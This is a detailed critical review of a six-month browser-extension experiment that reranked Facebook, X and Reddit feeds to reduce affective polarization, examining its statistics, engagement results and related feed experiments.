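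Participants answered these questions when they signed up, again in the week before the election on 5 November, and again between 10 and 20 January, just before the inauguration. Stray and colleagues then compared the change in each treated group with the change in the control group, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average gap on the thermometer rises from 40 to 43 degrees in the control group and from 40 to 41.5 in a treated group. The estimated effect is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 degrees, which counts as a reduction in polarization even though the treated group became more polarized. Stray and colleagues report only this difference, so readers can't tell whether polarization fell or just grew more slowly.

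The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had seen a changed feed for less time than that when they answered the surveys. When the pre-election survey opened on 29 October, the two Perspective rankings had been running for seven and a half weeks, and the other three for a little over three weeks on X and Reddit and eight days on Facebook. By the January survey, the Perspective rankings had been running for about four months and the others for about three. About 60% of the follow-up answers came from the earlier survey (5,700 against 3,739), and Stray and colleagues combine both surveys into one estimate.

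The researchers argue that users settle into a changed feed within about three months, so the study probably measured the long-run effect. That may be true of the January answers, but not of most of the data. The last survey took place while the rankings were still running, so it's unknown whether any change in feeling lasted after they ended.

The program that collected Facebook posts for Add News stopped working around the week of the pre-election survey. The one that rated posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed around 12 January, in the middle of the last survey. Both rankings then relied on older posts, which probably weakened the rankings a little.

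### The effect of each ranking

Each estimate has a standard error, which indicates how much the estimate would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study with new people. An estimate is significant at the conventional 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Stray and colleagues report rounded estimates and standard errors, and the intervals and p-values in the table are calculated from those figures.

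| Ranking | Change in polarization (SD) | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.027 | 0.012 | −0.051 to −0.003 | .02 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | 0.017 | −0.075 to −0.009 | .01 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | 0.019 | −0.052 to 0.022 | .43 |
| Both Perspective rankings together | −0.029 | 0.015 | −0.058 to 0.000 | .053 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | 0.019 | −0.057 to 0.017 | .29 |
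| Add News | −0.044 | 0.017 | −0.077 to −0.011 | .01 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | 0.018 | −0.046 to 0.024 | .54 |

Two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects on polarization, which is roughly what we would expect if all five worked equally well. If each one lowered polarization by 0.027 SD, with standard errors of about 0.018, each would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, so on average between one and two of the five would do so. The team acknowledged in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement of the results that it didn't have enough statistical power to tell the rankings apart.

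The same reasoning suggests that the two significant estimates are too high. With a standard error of 0.017, an estimate must reach 1.96 × 0.017 = 0.033 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.027 SD, a ranking's estimate can be significant only if chance pushes it above the true effect. The estimates of 0.042 and 0.044 could be right, but a repeat of the experiment would probably find smaller effects.

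The team had expected larger effects. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it planned for about 1,500 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. Every estimate is less than half that size. The researchers could detect an effect as small as 0.027 SD because they compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, which made the estimates more precise than planned.

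### Did penalising outrage and insults make the difference?

The most interesting comparison for bridging is between the two Perspective rankings, since they differed only in the penalties. Of the two, only the one with penalties had a significant effect. Stray and colleagues conclude that demoting some kinds of content may be an important part of reducing polarization.

The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas for social media, describes the evidence for promoting civil posts as "a single null result". It suggests that promoting such posts may not be enough without also demoting hostile content.

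The data don't support much of this, because a significant result and a non-significant one can be close together. The right test looks at the difference between the two effects:

0.042 − 0.015 = 0.027 SD

If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of this difference would be

√(0.017² + 0.019²) = √0.00065 ≈ 0.025

Both estimates use the same control group, so chance movement in that group cancels out when we subtract one from the other. With a control group about twice as large as each treated group, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.021. The difference is therefore about 1.3 standard errors from zero, for a p-value of about .2. If the estimates were independent, it would be only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. Stray and colleagues also report that the two rankings were not statistically distinguishable.

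If the penalties add 0.027 SD, a study would need four or five times as many people to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The interval for Uprank Bridging runs from a fall of 0.052 SD to a rise of 0.022 SD, so it could have worked as well as the version with penalties or had no effect.

Even if the penalties had clearly worked, the experiment could not have shown which of them mattered, so it can't settle whether platforms should demote moral outrage in particular. The formula had nine penalties, and the one for moral outrage was among the lightest. A ranking that penalised threats and insults but not moral outrage might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

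### How firm is the overall result?

Stray and colleagues planned from the start to combine all five rankings, so the pooled estimate is their main result. It is statistically significant at the usual .05 level, with a p-value of about .02. They counted people who kept the extension for at least one week, and the estimate barely changes if the cut-off is two days or two weeks instead. There are still several reasons for caution.

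The most quoted figure, a 1.5-degree drop in the thermometer gap, has weaker statistical support than the index. Stray and colleagues report it as part of the fall in polarization and compare it with two and a half years of average growth. The estimate is −1.480 with a standard error of 0.786, just short of significance (p = .06). The confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees, or about five years' growth, to a tiny rise. The question about friends isn't significant on its own either (p = .12). The index gives a clearer result because averaging several questions removes some of the noise.

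The index is also scaled oddly. The thermometer gap had an SD of 35.07 degrees, so its 1.48-degree change is 0.042 SD. The gap in comfort with friends from each party shrank by 0.034 SD. An index combining the two would normally show a change of about the same size or slightly larger, but the reported change is 0.027. The likely reason is that Stray and colleagues converted each of the four answers to SDs and averaged them, but didn't convert the average again. An average varies less than the answers that go into it, so its SD is smaller than 1. Measured in the index's own SD, the effect is probably closer to 0.04, though no more certain.

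The effect is small compared with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, which Cunningham (2023), discussing earlier experiments on Facebook, put at 1.1 SD. That is about 40 times the reported effect of 0.027 SD and more than 25 times the rescaled figure of 0.04 SD.

**Cooler feelings toward one's own party.** Participants' feelings toward the other party warmed by 0.025 SD (standard error 0.017), and their feelings toward their own party cooled by 0.028 SD (0.020). Neither change is significant on its own, but taken at face value, slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between the two ratings came from participants liking their own party less. A Democrat who becomes disillusioned with the party without feeling any better about Republicans counts as less polarized, but has not gained the mutual trust that Ovadya and Thorburn had in mind. But someone who feels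 less devoted to a party may also find it easier to work with its opponents, and the survey can't distinguish these cases.

With ten primary outcomes and five rankings, some results will look significant by chance. Neither the public registry entry nor the paper mentions a correction for this. A Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, making it 1% for the five rankings and 0.5% for the ten primary outcomes. Stray and colleagues mark two rankings, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News", as significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, so neither would pass. The pooled result would miss the 0.5% threshold by a wide margin.

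That correction is probably too strict for the pooled result, because polarization was more central than the other nine outcomes: four of the five rankings were designed to reduce it. Someone who wanted to know only whether the rankings reduced polarization, and had planned in advance to use the pooled estimate, could reasonably accept the p-value of .02 without correction. But outsiders couldn't check that plan in the October 2024 version of the registry entry, which hid the details of the design until the end of the trial.

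All five estimates are negative, which Stray and colleagues say suggests that many kinds of ranking might work. If no ranking had any effect and the five comparisons were independent, there would be only a 3% chance of this. But the comparisons all use the same control group, so if its members happened to become unusually polarized, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization. With a control group twice the size of each of the others, the chance of five negative estimates when no ranking has any effect is about 11%.

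The estimated effect shrinks to −0.015 SD (standard error 0.016) when Stray and colleagues leave out everyone who had used X on their computer in the two weeks before the rankings started. This drop is more likely to be noise than a sign that the rankings worked mainly by changing X. When the researchers keep people who used X for up to five minutes a week, the estimate goes back to −0.027. Given the number of survey answers in each sample, these estimates imply an effect of about −0.05 among people who hardly used X and about −0.03 among those who used it more. If changes to X were responsible, the people who used it more should show the larger effect. The result is still fragile, since removing about half the data is enough to lose it.

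The experiment is better evidence that researchers can slightly reduce polarization by changing a feed than that bridging reduces it. Stray and colleagues conclude that "bridging content" can improve some outcomes, but their pooled estimate includes Add News, which had the largest effect and did not involve bridging-based ranking. The combined effect of the two Perspective rankings just misses significance (p = .053). A simple average of the three rankings designed to find bridging posts, including Diverse Approval, is −0.023 SD, which is also not significant by a rough calculation.

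### Other attitudes, and a puzzle about trust

Stray and colleagues hoped that less dislike of the other party would come with other changes. The table shows the pooled results for other attitudes, well-being and knowledge in standard deviations (SDs).

| Outcome | Change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy for the other party | 0.012 | 0.028 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.020 | 0.018 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
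| How violent people think the other party is | 0.018 | 0.027 | −0.035 to 0.071 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | 0.019 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | 0.046 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Trust in people in general | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.005 to 0.119 |

Only trust changed significantly. For empathy and knowledge, the intervals are wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on polarization. The result for support for violence makes an improvement of even 0.02 SD unlikely. This matters because concern about political violence is one reason for reducing polarization, though Stray and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether affective polarization leads people to support violence.

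The Challenging Stereotypes ranking was designed to correct exaggerated ideas about political opponents, but its participants came to think the other party was slightly more supportive of violence (0.072 SD, standard error 0.037). This result falls just short of statistical significance and is one of 40 comparisons between a ranking and a survey outcome, so it may be due to chance.

The researchers tested news knowledge by showing people five headlines, two or three of which they had altered to make them false. Even Add News didn't raise scores (−0.089 SD, standard error 0.066). Among people who weren't Democrats, the five rankings together lowered scores by 0.147 SD (0.057), while Democrats' scores rose slightly. If this difference is real, the rankings left non-Democrats less informed, which the overall average doesn't show. But Stray and colleagues also split the results by race and sex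 for every outcome, and that many comparisons will produce a few large differences by chance. The effect on polarization was about the same for Democrats and everyone else.

It is unclear whether the rankings raised or lowered trust. The survey measured trust on a scale from 0 ("most people can be trusted") to 100 ("you can't be too careful in dealing with people"), so a higher number means less trust. Stray and colleagues report an increase of 1.7 points and call it an increase in trust, but they don't mention reversing the scale. If they did reverse it, the rankings made people slightly more trusting, which would fit with warmer feelings toward the other party; otherwise, the rankings made people slightly more wary.

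The first reading seems more likely, because researchers normally reverse such a scale before reporting a rise in trust, but the printed results don't confirm it. Trust was also only a secondary outcome, which the registry entry defined as a combination of this question and one about having friends from the other party. Stray and colleagues write that the combined measure also changed significantly, but the table column they cite is missing.

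The list of survey questions raises similar doubts about two of the null results. One of the two empathy questions is whether people find it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view, so agreement means less empathy. Unless the researchers reversed the scoring, the two questions would partly cancel out and the index would show little change even if empathy had changed. In one part of the paper, the violence question is whether participants' own party would be justified in using violence, but in the full questionnaire it is about the other party. Both problems are probably mistakes in the write-up.

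Participants also saw a single survey question in their feed about once a week, which the team hoped would detect short-term changes. Few people answered, and none of the results was significant. The question about feelings toward the other party got 2,721 answers. The estimated effect was toward colder feelings, but it was only about one standard error from zero.

### Who took part and who stayed

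The researchers recruited most participants through more than a dozen market research companies. They needed people who used Chrome on a computer and did at least 30% of their social media browsing there. They offered $10 and a chance to win $500 for keeping the extension and answering two later surveys, but few people were interested.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Started the screening survey | about 255,000 |
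| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Also kept the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the pre-election survey | 5,700 |
| Answered the January survey | 3,739 |

The Beknazar-Yuzbashev registration capped the last survey at about 12,000 people, and the team ended up with less than a third of that. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* mentions one avoidable cause, a bug that kept two-thirds of users from getting emails about the pre-election survey until 4 November. The researchers later concluded that many people had also been confused about when they would get paid.

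The polarization result is based on only about 5,000 of the 9,386 people, the 53% who answered at least one of the later surveys. The rest can't be included in the estimate because the researchers have no later answer to compare with their first.

Losing participants biases a comparison between groups if a ranking drives away a particular kind of person. For example, if a civil feed bored the angriest partisans until they removed the extension, the remaining participants would look less polarized even if nobody had changed their mind. Stray and colleagues checked for this and found that response rates in the treated and control groups differed by only 0.3 percentage points. They also found no sign that the rankings changed which kinds of people responded, judging by characteristics such as party, education and initial polarization. The one-week rule couldn't have caused such a bias either,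 because everyone's feed was unchanged for the first two weeks. The groups could still differ in a subtler way, but attrition isn't the study's main weakness.

The makeup of the sample makes it harder to apply the results to other people. The sample was 62% Democratic, including people who lean that way, and 43% had a college degree. Participants were also willing to let researchers record everything they saw on social media in return for $10. They may be more trusting than most Americans and perhaps easier to influence, or they may be less angry and so have less room to improve.

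The extension also changed only what people saw on a computer. Participants kept the platforms' normal feeds on their phones, where most social media use takes place. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect if a platform applied a ranking everywhere. They also expect this because people who become less polarized may share posts that are less divisive with their friends, and because politicians and journalists may change how they write once a different style gets them more attention. The point about politicians and journalists is Ovadya's original argument. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered users can't test either of these effects. Creators might also learn to imitate the wording that a classifier rewards without becoming any fairer to their opponents.

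### Jigsaw's role and the state of the evidence

Google's Jigsaw partly paid for the two groups that tested its own classifiers. It was one of the experiment's eight funders, which also included Project Liberty and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two Jigsaw employees, Beth Goldberg and Tin Acosta, are co-authors, and they set up the Perspective rankings with Emily Saltz. Stray and colleagues nevertheless declare no competing interests. They disclose the funding and affiliations elsewhere in the paper, but readers might have expected the declaration to mention Jigsaw's stake in the result.

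There are some safeguards against bias. None of the four authors who analysed the data lists an affiliation with Jigsaw, and the team registered its outcomes in advance. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge said the project had cost almost a million dollars by the midpoint, all of it donated "without strings attached". The result was also not a clear success for Jigsaw, since one of its two rankings had no detectable effect.

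Most of the contest's judges also became co-authors. One of them, Magdalena Wojcieszak, was on the team that designed Add News. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had said it would anonymize entries and keep judges away from any in which they had an interest.

Stray and colleagues released the paper as a preprint on 20 March 2026, and the Prosocial Design Network was still citing that version at the start of September. The network rates the approach of promoting civil posts as "emergent". Little criticism of the statistics has been published so far, but in an April 2026 lecture, Ceren Budak, a co-author, discussed how hard it had been to construct the outcome measures and how much the project relied on toxicity scores.

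When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team announced the results, it hadn't yet analysed the text of the 196 million items that participants saw. It expects to write at least two more papers and then release the anonymised data. Other researchers could then determine whether higher scores on the trust scale mean more trust or less, and separately estimate the effects before the election and in January. They could also check whether the people whose feeds became most civil were the ones whose feelings changed.

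## The six-month field experiment: time use, engagement and user experience

A company considering one of these rankings would want to know whether people would use its platform less. The title of Stray and colleagues' paper includes the words "without Sacrificing Engagement", and their Perspective ranking with penalties, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, left total time on Facebook, X and Reddit almost unchanged. But time fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, and these figures cover only use on computers.

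### How the researchers measured use

Every minute, the browser extension recorded whether Facebook, X or Reddit was the page in use, and it also recorded each new post that came into view. The researchers used both records to calculate each person's daily active time on each platform. They also counted 84 million engagement events, such as likes and shares.

The researchers had planned to report an engagement rate, which the registration by Beknazar-Yuzbashev defined as the number of engagement signals divided by the number of posts seen. Someone who likes 6 of the 100 posts they see has a rate of 6%. But a software fault made the record of Facebook views before September unreliable, which left the researchers without a sound baseline for the before-and-after comparison, so they reported the raw count of engagement signals instead. The count is harder to interpret because it could fall just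 because people saw fewer posts. If the same person later sees 50 posts and likes 3, their count halves but their rate is still 6%.

The registration also made active time "summed across all three treated platforms" a primary outcome, with time on each platform as a further breakdown. An earlier plan, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, had listed both measures. The paper's abstract gives only the results for individual platforms.

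### Less Facebook and Reddit, more X

The table shows the results for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. The averages are low because they include people who rarely or never use a given platform.

| Platform | Average minutes per day | Change | Standard error | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.58 | −0.37 | 0.119 | −7% |
| X | 2.96 | +0.48 | 0.086 | +16% |
| Reddit | 1.81 | −0.22 | 0.066 | −12% |
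| All three | 8.55 | −0.06 | 0.145 | −1% |

Participants spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook, 13 seconds less on Reddit and 29 seconds more on X. The overall change in time spent is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of −4.0% to +2.6%.

The row for all three platforms is not the sum of the other rows, and Stray and colleagues don't explain why. The three averages add up to 10.35 minutes, and the three changes add up to −0.11 minutes. Perhaps a minute in which someone switched between two platforms counted towards both but only once in the total. The discrepancy matters because, for every ranking, the separate changes add up to a worse result than the reported total. For Challenging Stereotypes, the reported total is a gain of 0.06 minutes, but the separate changes add up to a loss of 0.25 minutes.

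| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.06 (0.145) |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 (0.150) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.06 (0.120) |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 (0.169) |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 | −0.30 (0.144) |

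Diverse Approval had nearly the opposite pattern. It made no clear difference on Facebook or Reddit but cut time on X by 17%, and it was the only ranking to reduce the three-platform total significantly, by 3.6%. It replaced political posts with posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, but Challenging Stereotypes used a similar method and time on X went up, so the method alone may not explain the drop. Posts picked to suit an average member of each party may have been duller, or the language model may have predicted poorly which posts would suit them.

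Engagement followed a similar pattern. Under the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking, people liked, shared or otherwise engaged 9% less on Facebook and 24% more on X. Total engagement rose by 0.19 events per day from an average of 5.99, which was not statistically significant. Diverse Approval lowered the total by 9% and Challenging Stereotypes raised it by 11%, and both changes were significant. The other two rankings made no clear difference to it.

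### The pooled figures cover only two rankings

According to the paper's abstract, the five rankings together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on X. These figures appear to be wrong, because they match the estimate for the two Perspective rankings alone.

| Change in minutes per day | Reported for all five | Reported for the two Perspective rankings | Simple average of the five |
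|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.368 | −0.369 | −0.288 |
| X | +0.319 | +0.319 | +0.133 |
| Reddit | −0.195 | −0.195 | −0.116 |
| All three | −0.186 | −0.186 | −0.118 |

The four pooled estimates for engagement events also match exactly, which rules out coincidence.

The likely cause is the way the researchers lined up people's start dates, though this is an inference from their description of the method. On a given date, the pooled model compares people who joined at the same time and are the same number of days from the start of their treatment. Members of the control group have no real start date, so the researchers assigned them either 6 September, when the first ranking started, or 14 days after they joined, whichever was later.

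This suits the two Perspective rankings, which did start on 6 September. The other three started in October, so most people in those groups had no control participants with the same start date. The model could compare them only with one another, and since they all started treatment together, they added nothing to the estimate. A few people who joined in late September would still have had matches, which may be why the Facebook figures differ by 0.001.

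The estimates for single rankings don't have this problem, because the researchers gave the control group a matching start date for each one. The survey results, including those on polarization, come from a simpler model that doesn't match start dates.

The rise of 0.32 minutes on X is therefore best read as the effect of the two Perspective rankings. A simple average across all five rankings is less than half as large, and it combines four increases with one large decrease. This correction makes the 0.32-minute figure more relevant to content-based bridging, but it weakens the suggestion that people on X generally respond well to prosocial rankings.

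### Why time on X might have risen

Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to change its ranking in a way that improves outcomes for either business or society without harming the other. When announcing the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team said it didn't know why use rose on X and fell elsewhere.

X's ranking may annoy people enough to shorten their visits. This would fit the finding by Milli and colleagues that users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in a chronological feed. But X would have had good reason to find and fix such a problem, and Diverse Approval, which also changed the political posts, reduced time on X.

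Another possibility is that the groups differed from the start. Among people with recorded use of X before the rankings began, the control group averaged 6.5 minutes a day and the five treated groups averaged 5.6. On Facebook, the control group averaged 10.4 minutes and the treated groups 11.4. Neither gap is statistically significant. The analysis subtracts starting differences, but this doesn't fully remove their effect if people's use changes in proportion to its starting level.

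If everyone's use of X on a computer later fell by a third, the control group would lose 2.2 minutes and the treated groups 1.9, which would look like a rise of 0.3 minutes caused by the rankings. The same calculation for Facebook gives an apparent fall of 0.3 minutes. Both figures are close to the reported effects. The imbalance in starting use can't be the whole explanation, because the calculation gives a small rise on Reddit, where the researchers found a fall. The paper also doesn't give starting averages for each ranking, so readers can't check whether the two Perspective groups had the same imbalance.

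The standard errors may also be too small. The standard deviation of early X use was more than 20 minutes, so a few heavy users can shift a group's average considerably. Stray and colleagues chose a method that gains precision from the large number of days in the data. More days reduce day-to-day noise, but they do little to reduce the error from heavy users being split unevenly between groups by chance.

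### What people said about their experience

The surveys also included questions from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey of people's experiences on social media. For each platform, participants said whether any of these had happened in the previous two weeks:

- They had a meaningful connection with others.
- They saw or experienced something that affected them negatively.
- They learned something useful or important.
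- They saw something they considered bad for the world.

Stray and colleagues combined the answers into one index, on which a lower score means a worse experience. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.038 SD (standard error 0.012). The evidence for this drop is stronger than the study's evidence for lower polarization, because the drop (p-value about .002) would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten primary outcomes.

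Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) account for most of the fall. Three rankings had no significant effect: Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (−0.016, standard error 0.019); Uprank Bridging (−0.025); and Diverse Approval (−0.010). Of the two rankings that significantly reduced polarization, the one with Perspective's penalties therefore looks better for users than Add News.

The abstract describes more reports of negative experiences, while the main text describes a fall in positive ones. Either could lower the index, and the paper gives no results for the separate questions, so it's unclear which happened. The researchers had registered the questions as two outcomes but merged them because the original survey treats them as one instrument.

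Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting and that people dislike posts that contradict their beliefs. They also suggest that the two rankings may have replaced political posts people valued with posts from strangers. The last explanation can't account for the Add News result, since that ranking didn't remove anything, according to the paper. It doesn't fit Diverse Approval very well either, since that ranking replaced political posts without a detectable fall in the index. In the announcement, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team added that it had not really tested the rankings on users beforehand.

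A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is at fault, since someone who reads more news about a war may correctly report seeing something bad for the world. But engagement can be a misleading sign of satisfaction. Participants who got the Challenging Stereotypes ranking engaged with 11% more posts but reported a worse experience, so a company that looked only at engagement would have considered that ranking a success.

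### Does polarization fall "without sacrificing engagement"?

The data for one ranking, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", are consistent with the claim. It lowered polarization and made no detectable difference to total desktop time on Facebook, X and Reddit. But no company earns its money from all three platforms, so Meta has no reason to accept a loss because a competitor gains. If the estimates are right, Meta would lose 7% of desktop time on Facebook, Reddit would lose 12%, and only X would gain.

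The total also depends on how much people use X. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who, before the rankings began, had used X for more than five minutes a week, active time on the three platforms fell by 0.43 minutes a day (standard error 0.11). The remaining participants had used X so little that increases there could do little to offset the losses elsewhere. This check probably also reflects only the Perspective rankings, since it seems to use the same pooled model.

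Total time fell by about 0.7 minutes a day among participants who weren't Democrats but hardly changed among Democrats. It also fell by about 0.7 minutes among those who weren't men and rose by 0.3 minutes among men. With so many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, because the sample leaned Democratic, a platform with more Republican users might see a larger drop in time spent.

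The experiment also left out much of what a company would need to know.

The time data leave out mobile apps, so someone who spent less time on Facebook on a computer may have made up for it on their phone.

The researchers did not report advertising revenue or ad views, and revenue can't be worked out from time spent alone. In an earlier trial that hid toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found that time on Facebook fell by 9% and ad views by 27% (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025).

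Companies care about retention, or whether people keep coming back. The registration by Beknazar-Yuzbashev included a measure of this, the share of users who still visited each platform in the fifth month compared with the first, but the paper doesn't report it. The time data can't replace this measure because they seem to count days after a participant removed the extension as days with no use, which would mix up leaving the study with leaving the platform. They contain about 169 days per person, although more than 40% of participants had removed the extension by 10 January.

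### What companies have learned from their own tests

Platforms have run much larger tests, though they publish few of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop with 18 people, most from seven large platforms. It supports its conclusions with public evidence where possible, including leaked Facebook documents. Stray and Milli, who also worked on the field experiment, are among its co-authors.

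The workshop's participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The Perspective rankings had no comparable effect, probably in part because they only reordered posts that the platforms' engagement predictions had already selected.

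Short tests can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality signals, including those that demoted clickbait, from the ranking for a holdout group of users and compared them with everyone else. After a month, the holdout group was more active than other users, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

Short-term and long-term effects also differed when YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group.

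These examples suggest that a ranking could reduce use of a platform at first but benefit the platform later. They also show that small changes in use matter to companies. The field experiment can't rule out a 4% loss of total desktop time under its most promising ranking, which is eight times the drop that YouTube measured at three weeks. Stray and colleagues report one average for the whole treatment period, so readers can't see whether the losses on Facebook and Reddit were shrinking or growing by the end.

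It's also uncertain whether the lesson about clickbait applies to outrage. People who click on a misleading headline soon realize it wasted their time, and they may learn to avoid the site. But an angry post about a real scandal may leave them upset but glad to have read it. Neither company's test shows how demoting posts like that would affect use of a platform over two years.

Platforms can also ask users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Since few people answer, companies train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform said its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the real answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive".

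In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that such surveys help to retain users. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta have since provided some in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The answers improved predictions of who would come back the next day, while answers about whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests did not.

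The team then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to rank some videos higher and others lower. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03% and reports of bad content fell by 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish a long-term benefit. They also didn't measure polarization, and people may be willing to return for videos that attack the other party.

Companies have also found that ranking changes have small effects on attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD within six months. Reports of specific experiences, such as bullying, change more readily. The field experiment fits this pattern, since its clearest survey result was on the Neely index. A company testing a bridging ranking for a few weeks would therefore probably notice changes in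 use and complaints long before it could detect a change in how users felt about their opponents.

Companies sometimes accept lower engagement. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently. Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons besides retention why a platform might value quality, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press.

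## Other experiments on live feeds

Stray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the penalties in their most promising ranking made a difference. An earlier, much shorter experiment on X comes closest to testing penalties alone, since it demoted hostile political posts without rewarding any others.

### Moving hostile posts down or up

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025.

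A browser extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a server, where a classifier picked out the political posts. A large language model then counted how many of the eight anti-democratic attitudes from Jia and colleagues' mock feed each political post expressed, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports that a third of political posts met this threshold, or 10.6% of everything participants saw.

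The researchers left all feeds unchanged for three days and then ran two experiments side by side for a week, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The table shows the effects on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95% intervals in brackets.

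| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

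The effects were about the same for Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. The in-feed questions appeared just after the place where a hostile post was or would have been, so people in the control group of the first experiment had often just scrolled past one. The change in warmth is more interesting because it was still there the next day.

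Neither result for next-day warmth is strong on its own (p = .035 and .036). The team had planned for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of about two degrees, but the confidence intervals were wider than planned, and the real chance was closer to 50%. The estimated effects may therefore be too large, as with the significant rankings in the six-month experiment. But two separate experiments gave opposite results, as predicted, and the chance of such results would be roughly 3 in 1,000 if hostile posts had no effect.

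The two effects are the same size, which is odd because the first experiment changed exposure to hostile posts much more than the second. Participants saw 158 posts a day on average, of which about 17 would have been hostile. The first experiment cut that number by 91%, or about 15 posts a day, while the second raised it by 23%, or about 4. Perhaps the inserted posts stood out because they came from strangers' feeds. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ a lot.

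This is decent evidence that demotion can work without any reward for compassion or reasoning. It is weaker evidence about demoting moral outrage. Piccardi and colleagues scored only political posts and required several hostile attitudes at once, so a furious post about a hospital scandal probably wouldn't have been moved, but it would lose points under Perspective's formula. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw a higher share of posts with partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or biased treatment of facts grew colder toward the other party. A narrower penalty might target those three kinds of post, though the finding is only a correlation.

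The engagement results differ between the preprint and the published version. The preprint reports no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts. But people who had hostile posts moved down in their feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group, a difference of 16%, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Losses of that size would matter to a company if they were real, but the study was too small to tell. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version does find slightly less time on the platform and fewer likes.

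### Hiding toxic posts altogether

In an experiment with 742 users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random share of participants for six weeks. One of the researchers describes the experiment in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

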